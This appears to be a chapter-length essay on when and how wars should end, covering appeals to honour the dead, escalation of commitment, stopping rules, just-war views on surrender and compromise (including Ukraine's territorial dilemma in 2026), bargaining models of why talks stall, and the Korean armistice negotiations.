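In April 2004 President George W. Bush said that withdrawing from Iraq would mean American soldiers had died in vain, and that he had promised their parents not to let this happen (Salon, 2011). Whether past deaths can be a moral reason to continue a war is a separate question from whether such appeals persuade people.

NC State's *Lessons for Obama in Study of Bush Efforts to ‘Frame’ Iraq War* (2009) describes a September 2006 survey of more than 1,300 Americans in which Bill Boettcher and Michael Cobb tested how appeals to honour the dead affect people's willingness to continue a war. They asked one group how many more casualties and how much more spending they would tolerate. Another group answered the same question after reading that some people wanted to complete the mission to honour the dead and make sure they had not died in vain. Reading this made people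 who thought the invasion had been right willing to accept significantly more casualties and spending, but people who thought the United States should have stayed out would then accept significantly less of both.

An appeal to the dead may therefore strengthen a leader's base while losing everyone else. Its effects also became inconsistent when Boettcher and Cobb attributed the sentence to a particular source. This limits what we can learn from the experiment about politics, where voters usually know who is making the appeal.

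A decision maker can win approval by persisting, even without appealing to the dead. Dorison, Umphres and Lerner (2021), in *Staying the Course*, ran three experiments with 3,888 participants and found that people place more trust in decision makers who escalate their commitment. The experiments were not about war, but if the finding applies there, a leader who stops for good reasons may still look unreliable. Voters also respond to how a war is going, however.

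Research on public support for American wars gives little sign that deaths by themselves make people want to fight on. Inlander's *Testing the Limits* reports a dispute between two political scientists, Christopher Gelpi and John Mueller. Gelpi argues that Americans support a war as long as they think they are winning, and that deaths matter much less. He points out that more than half still supported the Vietnam War after 20,000 American deaths, until the Tet Offensive of 1968 persuaded them that they could not win. Mueller replies that deaths do reduce support, which was falling before, during and after Tet as they accumulated. Neither account suggests that a leader who wants to stop should expect the public to demand more fighting for the sake of the dead.

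### Changing who reviews the war

The most obvious remedy is to have people who did not start the war decide whether to continue it. Kenneth Dunegan tested a similar idea in a working organisation and found that separating responsibility for the first decision from responsibility for later ones reduced escalation in some circumstances. A 2022 laboratory study by Schultze and Schulz-Hardt on whether a change of responsibility reduces escalation also had mixed results, according to FORRT's *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, a record of attempts to replicate Staw.

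New reviewers may also inherit their predecessors' commitments. Białek and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were more likely to keep eating a bland cake if someone else had put time, effort and money into it. A reviewer who has just met the families of dead soldiers could feel a much stronger pressure to continue the war.

Reviewers' past mistakes may also affect their judgment. In two experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting too long with a failing project and quitting a promising one too early have different effects on how much people escalate their commitment next time. A government choosing reviewers should ask candidates about such mistakes as well as their part in the present war.

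If Staw's effect is as unreliable as the replications suggest, the better argument for outside reviewers is that they have less to lose. They therefore need to be independent of the leader, which rules out a deputy who hopes to succeed him.

Scoring forecasts makes it harder for planners to keep promising success. A common method, the Brier score, squares the difference between the stated probability and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. Suppose a planner gives each of five offensives an 80% chance, and only one succeeds. The average score is (0.04 + 4 × 0.64) / 5 = 0.52, about twice the 0.25 that anyone could get by saying 50% every time. If the offensives were independent and the 80% figure were right, a record this poor would occur less than 1% of the time.

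The method also rewards honesty. A planner who believes that an attack has a 40% chance of success can expect a score of 0.24 by saying so and a worse score, 0.40, by saying 80%. But a planner may care more about pleasing a general than about a score. Accurate forecasts also would not have stopped Germany's leaders in 1917, who already thought they were losing.

A country can try to prevent that kind of gamble by changing the leader or changing what the leader stands to lose. Croco's findings suggest that a new leader should come from outside the group that started the war, because a political ally of the old leader would also be blamed for it. But the enemy may hold out for better terms if it expects the new leader to be more eager to end the war.

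The other option is to offer the existing leader a safe retirement. In the example of the offensive, suppose keeping office is worth 100 to him and losing it is worth nothing. The gamble is then worth 20, so he should settle if the settlement includes a safe retirement he values at more than 20. The offer has to lapse if he fights on and loses. If he could retire just as safely after a rout, he would gamble unless he valued retirement as highly as office.

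Such a promise is hard to make credible, since his supporters cannot bind themselves to keep it and his opponents may want revenge. It may also let someone who started an unjust war escape punishment. I think that is sometimes worth accepting for an earlier peace, but it could encourage the next leader considering such a war.

### Stopping conditions and how they fail

A government can also write down in advance what would make it stop. For example, it might decide before an offensive begins that the offensive will end if the army has not retaken a named city by June, unless the legislature votes to extend it. At that point nobody has deaths in the offensive or a failed attack to justify. Likewise, a bidder in the dollar auction who sets a limit of 50 cents before the first bid, and keeps to it, cannot lose more than 50 cents. Announcing the limit might also reduce the loss of trust that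 comes with stopping, because the leader would be keeping a promise.

A fixed rule can give the wrong answer through bad luck. In the earlier worked example, a strong army wins any single battle with probability 0.7 and a weak one with probability 0.4. If the government stops fighting after losing two of the first three battles, it will stop about 65% of the time with a weak army, but also about 22% of the time with a strong one. Waiting for more battles would reduce both kinds of error, but more people would die.

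A government that sets a maximum number of deaths in effect adopts the Quota View, whether or not it believes it, and could force its army to stop just short of victory. A rule that depends on a reported figure, such as territory under control, gives officers a reason to adjust the figure. A rule can also become irrelevant when the war changes. If a massacre begins in May, the government should reconsider what it is fighting for, whatever it decided about the city.

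An enemy that learns the rule can plan around it. A bidder who knows that A will never go above 50 cents can bid 55 and take the dollar. If a government publishes its withdrawal date or its limit on casualties, the enemy learns how long it has to survive or how many soldiers it has to kill. But if only the leader and a few advisers know the rule, they can quietly drop it when the time comes to follow it.

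A government can reduce this problem by giving the conditions in confidence to a legislative committee that includes the opposition. If a condition were met, the committee would review the war, and the fighting would end unless the committee voted to continue it. If someone leaked the conditions, the enemy still could not be sure that holding out until June would end the war, because the committee might vote to continue.

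## Choosing between victory, surrender and compromise

A government that ought to stop fighting can withdraw, surrender or offer terms, and one that is justified in fighting on can also press for victory. Victory secures the most of what a side with a just cause has a right to, but it usually takes the most lives. Surrender stops the killing soonest but lets the enemy set the terms. A compromise can save lives and still secure part of the cause, if the enemy agrees. Withdrawal needs nobody's agreement, but it leaves the people who live in the war zone to face whatever follows.

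### Getting out of a war that should end

Moellendorf later set out his advice on leaving a war as three principles. The principle of all due haste requires ending the war as quickly as reasonably possible. Injustice mitigation is the duty to keep pursuing a just cause, as far as is permissible, while winding the war down. Moral cost minimisation is the duty to limit the harm done by ending the war, giving priority to preventing gross violations of human rights.

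These principles can conflict. Suppose an army invaded a country to stop its government from persecuting a minority. The government fell, but an insurgency has made the war unwinnable at any acceptable cost. Planners compare three schedules for withdrawal:

| Schedule | Civilian deaths in the fighting before the army leaves | Civilians the insurgents kill afterwards | Total | Minority towns able to defend themselves |
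|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 200 | 3,000 | 3,200 | 2 of 10 |
| 9 months | 700 | 600 | 1,300 | 6 of 10 |
| 2 years | 1,800 | 300 | 2,100 | 8 of 10 |

The principle of all due haste supports leaving after three months, moral cost minimisation after nine, and injustice mitigation after two years. Moellendorf partly resolves this disagreement by using the other two principles to determine how much haste is reasonable. Nine months is then better than three, because staying longer adds 500 deaths in the fighting but prevents 2,400 later. Staying for two years would protect two more towns, but compared with nine months it would add 1,100 deaths in the fighting and prevent only 300 later.

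The figures for what happens after the army leaves are the least certain, and a government that does not want to admit failure has a motive to exaggerate them. The principle of all due haste is most useful as a presumption against such a government, which would have to show that each extra month prevents more harm than it causes. An army that invaded without a just cause, and has not acquired one since, cannot appeal to injustice mitigation.

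### What success in war entitles a side to

Moellendorf also takes from Lazar the principles that peace talks require good faith and that success in war creates no entitlements. A state that had no right to a province before the war does not gain one by capturing it. In the seventeenth century, the jurist Hugo Grotius described a different rule, under which a state owned any land it could seize and fortify, and any ship it could hold for 24 hours.

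Lazar rejects that rule partly because it encourages wars of conquest. He also thinks that every war, however just, violates the rights of innocent people. Only the defence of existing rights can justify those violations, so nobody should gain new rights through war. This applies to both sides, so a defender who captures an oilfield while driving out an invader must give it back. The defender may still impose measures that protect the rights it fought for, such as limits on enemy forces near the border, if they are proportionate and nothing milder would work.

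Rodin objects that this would make negotiating an end to a war impermissible, because what each side gets from negotiations depends at least partly on what it has won. In the earlier bargaining example, side A gets at least 60% of the province because it would probably win the war, whether or not it has a right to any of the land.

Moellendorf answers that people can criticise a demand as unjust without asking anyone to stop negotiating. The parties will often have plenty of selfish reasons to keep negotiating. If nobody could call a demand unjust, the only criticism left would be that it was bad tactics. He also accepts that the wronged side can be justified in conceding, as the lesser evil, something it has a right to.

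This is a good answer, because Lazar's principle restricts what a side may demand and leaves the victim free to concede it. For example, parents who pay a ransom do nothing wrong, even though the kidnapper has no right to the money. But the principle is little help to a mediator dealing with an aggressor who will stop only in exchange for something. The mediator needs the bargaining range to see which deals are possible, and can use the principle to judge how unjust each one is.

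### Unconditional surrender

The most a victor can demand is unconditional surrender, in which the losing side stops fighting without agreed terms. President Franklin Roosevelt announced it as an Allied aim in January 1943. Fabre divides the demand on Germany into two rules. Under the no-negotiation rule, the Allies would not discuss peace terms with the German authorities and would only tell them how to surrender. Under the no-recognition rule, the Nazi regime would cease to exist when the ceasefire began, and no German government would replace it.

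Walzer argues in *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977) that defeating an aggressor does not normally entitle the victor to conquer it and rebuild its political system, because its people keep their right to a political life of their own. He makes an exception for Nazi Germany because, in his view, its crimes threatened the values that make national independence worth respecting.

Walzer makes no exception for Japan, whose rulers he thinks had fought a more ordinary war of expansion. In July 1945 the United States, Britain and China called for the unconditional surrender of Japan's armed forces. American aircraft dropped atomic bombs on Hiroshima on 6 August and Nagasaki on 9 August. The next day Japan's government offered to surrender if the emperor kept his prerogatives. The Allies replied that he would be subject to their commander and that the Japanese people would choose their own form of government.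 Japan accepted, and the emperor stayed on the throne. Walzer argues that the Americans owed the Japanese an attempt at negotiation before they used the bomb. Historians still dispute whether an early assurance about the emperor would have ended the war sooner, but the possibility illustrates how refusing to discuss terms can prolong a war.

Lazar rules out unconditional surrender entirely, because innocent people on the losing side keep their rights whatever their government signs. Fabre replies to such critics that a victor can refuse to negotiate and still respect those rights. She thinks the refusal is wrong only if it leads to grave abuses or endangers a lasting peace. Lazar's better argument is that a victor must negotiate, even with someone like Hitler and however appalling that would be, if doing so would achieve the same war aims and kill fewer innocent people. This argument could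 still permit the Allies to demand Germany's unconditional surrender, since removing the Nazis was one of their war aims and Nazi leaders were unlikely to agree to it.

The losing side may have to accept even a wrongful demand. Fabre grants that leaders have no authority to sign away their people's right not to be raped or murdered. But if they are fighting an unjust war they cannot win, and the victor will in practice respect those rights, they may have a duty to surrender, because fighting on would get people killed for nothing. If the victor wants to be free to commit atrocities, the leaders are allowed to refuse.

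### When a side with a just cause should settle for less

Daniel Statman's *Ending War Short of Victory?* (2015) raises a problem for the view that a just war should sometimes end in compromise. War causes so much suffering that only a very large benefit could justify it, and Statman takes that benefit to be a clear and durable victory. This reasoning leads to what he calls a war of annihilation, in the style of the Prussian theorist Carl von Clausewitz, in which a side fights until the enemy can no longer resist.

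Statman's solution is contractarian, meaning it bases the rules of war on a fair agreement that benefits every party to it. In *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman (2019) apply the same approach to the ethics of war as a whole, and say the agreement is meant to promote peace and reduce the horrors of war.

An invented example shows why states might agree to limited endings. Two states expect to fight each other, and each has an even chance of winning. If the winner always pursues annihilation, the loser will suffer 100,000 deaths and the winner 40,000. If the winner stops after reversing the aggression, the loser will suffer 20,000 deaths and the winner 15,000, but there is a one in five chance of a second war like the first. Each state therefore expects 70,000 deaths if the winner pursues annihilation and 21,000 if the winner stops early, so both should prefer the limited ending.

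The argument is weakest against an enemy who has not accepted any such rule, a problem Statman addresses at the end of his paper. The political theorist Christopher Finlay, in *Ethics, Force, and Power* (2022), objects that contractarians treat war between decent states as the standard case, when they should start from wars against indecent ones. He adds that their theory requires power to be evenly distributed among states. A government that never expects to lose has little reason to agree to mercy for losers.

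Another reply to the case for annihilation doesn't depend on a contract. Once the invaders are back over the border, the defenders may already have most of the benefit of victory. The remaining benefit is mainly protection against another attack, so they have to decide how much risk of one they can accept.

Blum and Luban argue that a state must stop fighting once the risk it faces is one it can fairly be asked to bear. They call this the principle of Morally Justified Bearable Risk. Their comparison with everyday dangers is only a rule of thumb to correct for common errors in judging risk. Those errors can lead a state to make foreigners suffer for its own safety.

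Blum and Luban also think that states must invest in non-violent defences before they may use force abroad, which can change whether a last offensive is justified. Suppose cross-border raids kill 40 of a country's people a year. An offensive would reduce this to 10 but kill 300 foreign civilians. Over ten years it would save 300 people, as many as it killed. If shelters and early warning could reduce the deaths to 15 a year without killing anyone, the offensive would save only 50 more people than they would over ten years, while still killing 300 civilians.

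Fabre thinks that when a side with a just cause cannot win, how it should stop fighting depends partly on its military position. If it is still stronger than the enemy, it would be unfair to require it to surrender. It may offer peace terms, and must do so if this would protect people's basic rights better than the alternatives. The terms have to protect those rights and be likely to last. If the enemy refuses them and keeps violating its people's rights, it may fight on for the limited aim of protecting those rights, as long as it has a reasonable chance of success. If it is losing, it may have to surrender even if this does some damage to its standing. Fabre cites the Nixon administration's policy in Vietnam as an example of leaders fighting on to avoid such damage.

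Fabre thinks a peace that gives a country less than it is owed is unjust but can be justified if the country can reasonably be expected to consent to it. Nobody has a duty to accept mass killing, enslavement or a ruthless dictatorship. But if a country's people would keep their basic rights and the enemy would lay down its arms durably, Fabre thinks the country should normally stop fighting, even if it loses part of its territory.

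### Whether compromise rewards aggression

A compromise that saves lives in one war may encourage another, because other governments may conclude that invasion is worthwhile if an invader keeps some of what it took. In *Ending Wars and the Problem of Moral Hazard*, a chapter of *Ending Wars Justly*, Uzan (2025) accepts that compromise is sometimes necessary to end bloodshed, but argues that the parties must structure it carefully so that it does not reward aggression. He thinks other states will probably need to be involved.

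Outside states can help deter an invasion because a would-be aggressor weighs everything it expects to lose against what it might keep. Suppose a government thinks an invasion has an even chance of winning it a province worth 100, and expects to lose 30 in the fighting. Its expected gain is 20, so it invades. If it also expected to lose 25 from lasting sanctions whatever the result, it would expect a net loss of 5 and would do better not to invade, even though it might still keep the province.

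The losses an aggressor suffered in a past war therefore matter for deterrence, because the next aggressor can still avoid similar losses by not attacking. The current aggressor should ignore its past losses when deciding whether to fight on. If it will sign a settlement only when other states lift their sanctions, lifting them helps end this war but also reduces the losses that the next aggressor expects to suffer.

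Even when fighting on would deter future wars, the deaths it causes still need a justification. The defenders' soldiers would be dying partly to protect other countries, which could often contribute to deterrence in ways that kill far fewer people. The objection therefore supports penalizing aggressors more strongly than it supports refusing every compromise.

### May or must Ukraine accept the loss of territory?

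Ukraine faces this choice now. In talks in Abu Dhabi in November 2026, Russia demanded about 5,180 square kilometres of the Donbas (the eastern Donetsk and Luhansk regions) that its army had failed to capture, according to Gândul's *Discuțiile de pace de la Abu Dhabi bat pasul pe loc*. American negotiators asked whether Ukraine would withdraw from the Donbas if it could join NATO. According to Axadle's *Zelensky Says US Proposed Ukraine Cede Territory for NATO Membership*, President Volodymyr Zelensky said Ukraine was not prepared to give up territory, but he would put the question to a referendum if the country got a full package of security guarantees, a strong army and money for reconstruction.

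In a 2023 essay in Ethics & International Affairs, Moellendorf denied that Ukraine had any duty to make concessions, but allowed that negotiations might become reasonable later. Since then, Ukraine's summer 2023 counteroffensive has failed and the war has become one of attrition, so his judgment about the prospects of success needs reassessing.

Finlay makes a case for resistance that depends less on the odds. He argues that Ukraine's war resembles defence against slavery more than defence against murder. An enslaver holds a permanent, uncontrolled power to hurt and kill, whether or not he uses it. If Russia conquered Ukraine, every Ukrainian would live under that kind of power, including those who were never arrested or tortured. The war therefore protects tens of millions of people, and Finlay concludes that it can justify almost unlimited harm. He thinks nobody can insist that Ukraine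 stop until it has a credible offer of peace with military guarantees.

Finlay is right that counting lives saved would miss much of what Ukraine is fighting for, but his figure of tens of millions applies to the conquest of the whole country. When the choice is whether to give up the rest of the Donbas, the people directly affected are those who live there. Mediafax's *În negocierile pe Ucraina, în culise, se caută un compromis* put their number at 190,000 in February 2026. Ukrainians' willingness to sacrifice for freedom also cannot by itself justify harm to people who have not agreed to it.

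Withdrawal could also endanger the rest of the country by making another invasion easier. Ukraine has been fortifying this part of Donetsk since 2014, and analysts cited in Report's *NYT* (2026) warn that giving it up could help Russia launch a larger offensive. Suppose 30 million people live in the rest of Ukraine. If withdrawal raised the chance of a later Russian conquest by one percentage point, the expected number of people coming under Russian rule would rise by 300,000, more than live in the area itself. The calculation could favour the trade if NATO membership lowered the chance of conquest by more than losing the fortifications raised it.

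Davis and Thomas (2025), two American army officers, argue for such a trade in *A More Perfect Peace*. They suggest that Ukraine could give up Crimea and the Donbas in return for a formal peace treaty and NATO membership, while Russia withdrew from the parts of Kherson, Zaporizhzhia and Kharkiv left outside the deal. Russia might refuse to pay reparations but agree to buy the land, partly with fuel and raw materials. They take no position on whether it would be just for Ukraine to fight on.

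They argue that Ukraine would be easier to govern without regions that used to lean towards Russia, and less likely to face another war over the naval base at Sevastopol. Russia would get a neighbour that was bound by NATO's collective policies and didn't need to build its own nuclear weapons. They reply to the objection about rewarding aggression that Russia would have suffered horrendous losses and would give back some of what it took. They accept that trading territory for peace alone would probably invite another attack.

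The proposal is better as strategy than as an account of justice. A more united electorate is a poor reason to hand people over to an occupying army, and some of those people have stayed in the Donbas because Ukraine still holds it. Russia may also refuse, since its foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, has rejected Ukrainian membership of NATO whatever happens to the territory. All 32 NATO members would also have to approve Ukraine's membership.

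Ferraro and Freller (2026), in *Beyond Just and Unjust Peace*, compare such outcomes by asking whether each would stop the violence, how close it would come to justice, how stable the peace would be and how feasible the outcome is. They sort nine outcomes into three classes. The table gives one of their historical comparisons for each outcome and their view of its feasibility in March 2026.

| Class | Outcome | Comparison | Feasibility |
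|---|---|---|---|
| Just | Aggressor defeated, with full consequences | Germany after 1945 | Highly unlikely |
| Just | Aggressor defeated, with limited consequences | Soviet withdrawal from Afghanistan, 1989 | Unlikely |
| Unjust but justifiable | Armistice that freezes the conflict | Korea, 1953 | Moderate to high |
| Unjust but justifiable | Agreement with concessions by both sides | Egypt and Israel, 1979 | Moderate to high |
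| Unjust but justifiable | Agreement with concessions by the victim only | Finland, 1940 | Moderate to high |
| Unjust but justifiable | Long conflict that freezes and flares up | India and Pakistan | Moderate to high |
| Fully unjust | Aggressor wins, with limited demands | Georgia, 2008 | Unlikely |
| Fully unjust | Aggressor wins and imposes a regime | Vichy France | Unlikely |
| Fully unjust | Aggressor wins and annexes the country | Baltic states, 1940 | Unlikely |

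Ferraro and Freller think an armistice or a treaty with concessions by both sides would best balance justice and stability. An armistice would be less stable, but Ukraine would not have to recognise Russia's gains as lawful and could still hope to reverse them. A treaty might recover some land and end Ukraine's claim to the rest. They do not say how much justice is worth giving up for a given gain in stability, and their middle category rules out little, since it includes both fighting on and giving up land for nothing but peace. This fits their view that only Ukrainians can take responsibility for the choice.

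An armistice on the present front line would leave people under an occupation that Ukraine cannot currently end. A Ukrainian withdrawal from the rest of the Donbas would put more people under occupation, which is much harder to justify. At a minimum, the residents would need time, money and safe routes to leave, and many would still lose their homes.

Ukraine may therefore accept an armistice that leaves Russia in control of land it has already taken, because this could save many lives without putting anyone else under Russian control. It might also be justified in withdrawing from land it still holds if that made the rest of the country much safer. On Fabre's test, it would have a duty to accept a loss only if its people kept their basic rights and Russia durably stopped fighting. No offer under discussion in November 2026 clearly met those conditions. But even if Ukraine has no duty to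 give up land, not every attempt to recover it is justified. An offensive to retake Crimea, for example, would have to be worth the deaths it caused.

Polling cited by Ferraro and Freller shows that most Ukrainians still opposed territorial concessions in December 2025, though support had grown since 2022. Ukraine's constitution requires a referendum before the country can cede land, and the law forbids referendums under martial law, as Vesti.bg's *Москва постави условие за мир* explains. Unless the law changes, Ukrainians could vote on a settlement only after the fighting had stopped for long enough for the government to lift martial law. Even then, a national majority could outvote the residents of the Donbas, who have the most to lose.

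## Opening talks without inviting harsher demands

A government that has decided what terms it could accept still has to propose talks to the enemy. The enemy may take the offer as a sign of weakness and respond by demanding more or fighting harder. If both governments fear this, neither may make a serious offer for years, even though both would prefer a settlement to more fighting.

### How the fear of revealing weakness can block every offer

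In *Fighting Rather than Bargaining* (2007), Fearon models a government fighting rebels who may be strong or weak. It can never defeat strong rebels, but weak ones may collapse at any time. Only the rebels know which they are. The government can make offers as often as it likes, but it can change the terms after the rebels accept.

An invented example shows why this last assumption matters. The two sides are fighting over a province that yields 100 a year. The war wastes 20 of this and leaves each side with 40. Weak rebels collapse at a rate of 0.25 a year, the government thinks the rebels are equally likely to be strong or weak, and both sides discount the future at 10% a year. Strong rebels can get 40 a year for ever by fighting, so they will not settle for less. Weak rebels would settle for about 11, because they will probably lose everything within a few years. Fearon's argument then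 runs as follows:

1. The government would like to offer something like 30, which weak rebels might accept and strong ones would refuse.
2. Rebels who accepted would show that they were weak, and the government would then cut its offer to 11. Economists call this a ratchet effect.
3. Weak rebels therefore refuse too, hoping that the government will take them for strong ones and offer 40.
4. The government could try to win over weak rebels with a large first payment. But rebels who refused it would look strong, and could expect an offer of 40 soon afterwards. If the government can change its terms every month, the payment would have to be about 278, nearly three times what the province yields in a year. Strong rebels would take that much as well, and then go back to war.
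5. The government therefore has to choose between offering 40 straight away and fighting on. Fighting costs it 20 a year, because a settlement at 40 would leave it with 60. Victory would bring it another 40 a year for ever, which is worth 400 now. Fighting on pays as long as the government thinks the rebels are more than 20% likely to be weak, since 0.2 × 0.25 × 400 = 20.
6. The longer the rebels survive, the stronger they look. After about five and a half years, the probability that they are weak has fallen from 50% to 20%, and the government offers 40. Strong and weak rebels both accept, so accepting reveals nothing and gives the government no reason to cut the offer.

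Until then, the government makes only offers it knows the rebels will refuse. Weak rebels have a one-in-four chance of surviving that long.

Hidden military strength can prolong a war even when both sides can bind themselves to a deal. Fearon and Jin find that without binding promises there can also be long periods with no chance of a settlement, when the two sides may fight on without changing their demands. This is closer to what historians describe than a model of constant haggling.

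Such silences may have causes other than the ratchet effect. The Allies made Nazi Germany no serious offers after January 1943, and Fearon attributes this largely to their belief that Hitler would not keep a deal. Outsiders who want to help need to know which explanation applies. They can offer to guarantee a settlement if the combatants fear that the enemy will raise its demands, but better military analysis may do more good if the combatants are overconfident.

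### When governments agree to talk

In Fearon's model, a side reveals weakness only by accepting terms. The political scientist Oriana Skylar Mastro argues that even being willing to talk can do so. According to Eric Min's summary of her "costly conversations thesis" in *Words of War* (2025), a government refuses to talk while it fears that the enemy will infer weakness. It becomes more open to talks once it believes it has shown enough strength to prevent that inference, and once the enemy has little capacity to exploit any weakness it does see. The best time to propose talks may therefore be just after a successful defence, when a government feels less need for them.

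Neither condition held for the United States in December 1950, when Chinese troops were driving American-led forces back down the Korean peninsula. The diplomat George Kennan and Secretary of State Dean Acheson advised against seeking a ceasefire because the Communist leaders would think Washington would accept any terms it could get. By June 1951 each side had shown that it could hold a line, and both privately wanted talks. Yet Min notes that Mao Zedong wrote that month that China should wait for the other side to ask. A show of strength may reduce the fear of looking weak without removing it.

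I. William Zartman's ripeness theory, for many years the leading account of when combatants start negotiating, gives more weight to pain. Combatants seek a settlement when they feel trapped in a painful deadlock, do not expect to win, and think that negotiation offers a way out. Critics object that one can recognise a ripe moment only afterwards, because the only test of whether the combatants were suffering enough is whether the talks succeeded.

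Zartman's defenders can answer that ripeness is necessary for talks but does not guarantee their success, and that leaders' statements can provide independent evidence of ripeness. Chinese and North Korean leaders, for example, said privately in 1951 and 1952 that they could not sustain an indefinite war. But mediators usually cannot read such statements during the war, so the theory is easier to test afterward than to use at the time.

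Talks also end some wars that have not reached a deadlock. Russia agreed to negotiate with Japan in 1905 because it was losing, after defeats on land at Mukden and at sea at Tsushima. Perhaps a stalemate matters mainly because it destroys hopes of victory, which a string of defeats can also do.

### When talks end wars and when they buy time

Min collected data on 92 wars between states from 1823 to 2003 and found 189 separate periods of negotiation. About a quarter of these ended the war. Min also distinguishes talks the combatants sought themselves from talks that happened mainly because outsiders pressed for them.

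| Who brought the talks about | Periods of talks | Periods that ended the war | Median length |
|---|---|---|---|
| The combatants | 113 | 38 (34%) | 8 days |
| Outsiders | 76 | 11 (14%) | 9.5 days |
| All | 189 | 49 (26%) | 9 days |

Talks have become more common since 1945, when governments began to build a large network of institutions to promote peace. Combatants negotiated on 11% of war days before 1945 and on 28% afterwards. Min finds that outsiders brought about 23% of the earlier talks and 67% of the later ones.

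Before 1945, talks were more likely to begin when the previous 60 days of fighting had clearly favoured one side. Since then, fighting has had no clear effect on when talks begin. In both periods, however, talks were more likely to produce a settlement when recent battles had favoured one side. This fits the theory that combatants settle once they have learned enough about each other from fighting, but it fits poorly with the view that settlements come mainly from deadlock.

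Min calls talks insincere if at least one side is using them for something other than reaching an agreement, usually to shift blame for the war or to gain time to rearm. Outside pressure makes such talks easier, because a government that agrees to talk under pressure doesn't look weak. In the Falklands War of 1982, US Secretary of State Alexander Haig began mediating three days after Argentina invaded the islands. Britain used the weeks of talks to bring its forces across the Atlantic, and the fighting ended only with talks on Argentina's surrender.

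In Min's data, the side that was attacked tends to do better in the fighting that follows failed talks. One likely reason is that an attacker has prepared for the war and its victim has not, so the victim gains more from a delay. Using talks to buy time may therefore help a country with a just cause, but it also gives the enemy a reason to refuse future talks.

Combatants who want peace often start talks without any pressure, which leaves outsiders with those who don't, so the gap between 34% and 14% does not show that outside pressure does harm. Min argues that outsiders do not simply pick the hardest wars, because about half of the 151 outside efforts recorded between 1945 and 1999 came in the first third of a war. None of those early efforts stopped the fighting, and 61 of the 75 produced no talks or no concessions. This is good evidence that early pressure rarely works by itself, but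 weaker evidence against trying it, since a failed attempt may do little harm compared with another year of war. Pressure also sometimes works quickly. In 1906 the United States and Mexico pushed Guatemala, El Salvador and Honduras into talks that ended their war the next day.

### Ceasefires, secrecy and mediators

A government that wants to talk has to decide whether to insist on a ceasefire first. Without one, people will die while diplomats argue about procedure. In May 2025, for example, Russian and Ukrainian delegations met in Turkey and agreed to exchange prisoners but not to stop fighting, and a day later Russia launched what was then its largest drone attack of the war, according to Chernykh and Miller (2025).

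But a pause can also make it easier to hold out. Ramos-Mercado's *Reasons for Peace* models a war in which each side has a small chance of being obstinate, meaning it will never compromise. Ordinary combatants imitate obstinate ones, hoping the enemy will give in first. Losses from fighting make this imitation harder to keep up, so a pause lets it continue for longer. In an expanded version of Min's data, days of talks that coincided with a pause in major battles were followed by more time spent fighting.

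The simple comparison can't show that the pauses made these wars longer, since combatants may be more likely to pause in wars that would have been long anyway. Ramos-Mercado tries to isolate the effect by using changes in countries' populations and industrial capacity, and gets estimates orders of magnitude larger than those from the simple comparison. A difference that large is a reason for caution. Still, the risk in the model is real. A pause saves lives in the end only if it reduces the total fighting rather than merely postponing the next offensive.

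Secrecy is useful mainly against audiences other than the enemy. It keeps soldiers and voters from concluding that defeat is near, and it lets negotiators try out concessions without defending them in public. During the Soviet-Finnish war of 1939–40, the Soviet ambassador to Sweden and the Finnish playwright Hella Wuolijoki made the first contacts by secretly exchanging notes at a Stockholm hotel. Either government could have disowned such a contact. But the enemy can draw the same conclusions from a secret offer as from a public one, and it may leak the secret offer as proof that the other side is desperate.

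A mediator can hide which side asked for talks. In 1905 Japan, which was winning, quietly asked President Theodore Roosevelt to offer to mediate. Russia could then accept an American invitation instead of asking Japan for peace. The delegates reached a treaty after twelve sessions in Portsmouth, New Hampshire. Min counts these talks as sought by the combatants, which shows that mediation is different from outside pressure.

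A mediator can also protect a side that is willing to settle when the other is not. Suppose the mediator privately asks both governments whether they would accept a particular division of a province, and announces the answers only if both say yes. A government that says no does not learn whether the other would have agreed. This works only if both trust the mediator to keep their answers secret. It also does not prevent the ratchet effect after both have said yes, when a government may still try to change the terms.

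### Whether promises to an enemy bind

Talks are of little use if neither side expects the other to keep its word. In *On the Law of War and Peace* (1625), Grotius argued that promises to enemies are binding because enemies are still human beings, and any competent adult can acquire a right from a promise. He applied this even to pirates and tyrants, reasoning that someone who knowingly makes a deal with a pirate cannot later give the pirate's crimes as a reason for breaking it.

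Grotius thought that someone who extorts a promise by an unjust threat should normally release the victim from it. But he held that nations had agreed to a different rule for formal wars between sovereigns, where a promise binds even if it was made out of fear. Without such a rule, he argued, nobody could limit these wars or end them. This is a strong argument, because the losing side signs almost every peace under threat. If such promises did not bind, the winner could not trust anything the loser offered, and would have a reason to fight on to total conquest.

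Grotius allowed a side to withhold what it had promised if the enemy had broken its own part of the bargain. Walzer holds that a state in a "supreme emergency", such as imminent defeat by the Nazis, may break the rules that protect civilians. By the same reasoning, one could also allow a state to break a promise to an enemy if keeping it would lead to mass murder.

This exception is hard to reject when a state has promised to hand over people whom the enemy will kill. But a general exception for emergencies would make any side close to defeat harder to trust, and such a side may have little to bargain with except its word. The exception is easier to defend if the state openly refuses to carry out one clause and lets the enemy withdraw something in return than if it made the promise as a trap.

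### The Korean armistice talks, 1951–53

In the Korean War, North Korea and China fought South Korea and the United Nations Command, a mainly American force. By the summer of 1951 the front had settled near the 38th parallel, the line that had divided Korea before the war. On 23 June the Soviet delegate to the United Nations, Jacob Malik, used a radio broadcast to suggest an armistice. Even then, neither side wanted to be the one to ask for talks. The American commander, Matthew Ridgway, broadcast on 29 June that he had heard the other side "may wish a meeting", and China waited three more days before agreeing.

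Talks opened on 10 July at Kaesong, behind Communist lines. Communist newspapers printed photographs of the UN delegates arriving under white flags, as if they had come to surrender. Meeting there had given the Communists the kind of propaganda that both sides had tried to avoid, and the UN side later insisted on moving to Panmunjom, a more clearly neutral site.

The delegates agreed on an agenda within about two weeks. They then argued over whether the armistice line should follow the 38th parallel, as the Communists wanted, or the front, which was mostly farther north. Formal sessions got nowhere, so in August they moved the question to a smaller group. The discussion there became more relaxed, and the Communist delegates began to consider the line on a map. Some of the same people attended both kinds of meeting, so the setting itself probably helped.

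The Communists broke off the talks on 23 August, accusing the UN side of flying over the neutral zone. UN offensives that autumn helped bring them back on 25 October, and by late November the two sides had agreed to use the front line as the armistice line, with a demilitarised zone around it. The UN side promised to keep to the existing line if the two sides completed the whole armistice within 30 days. Communist forces used the month to reinforce their positions.

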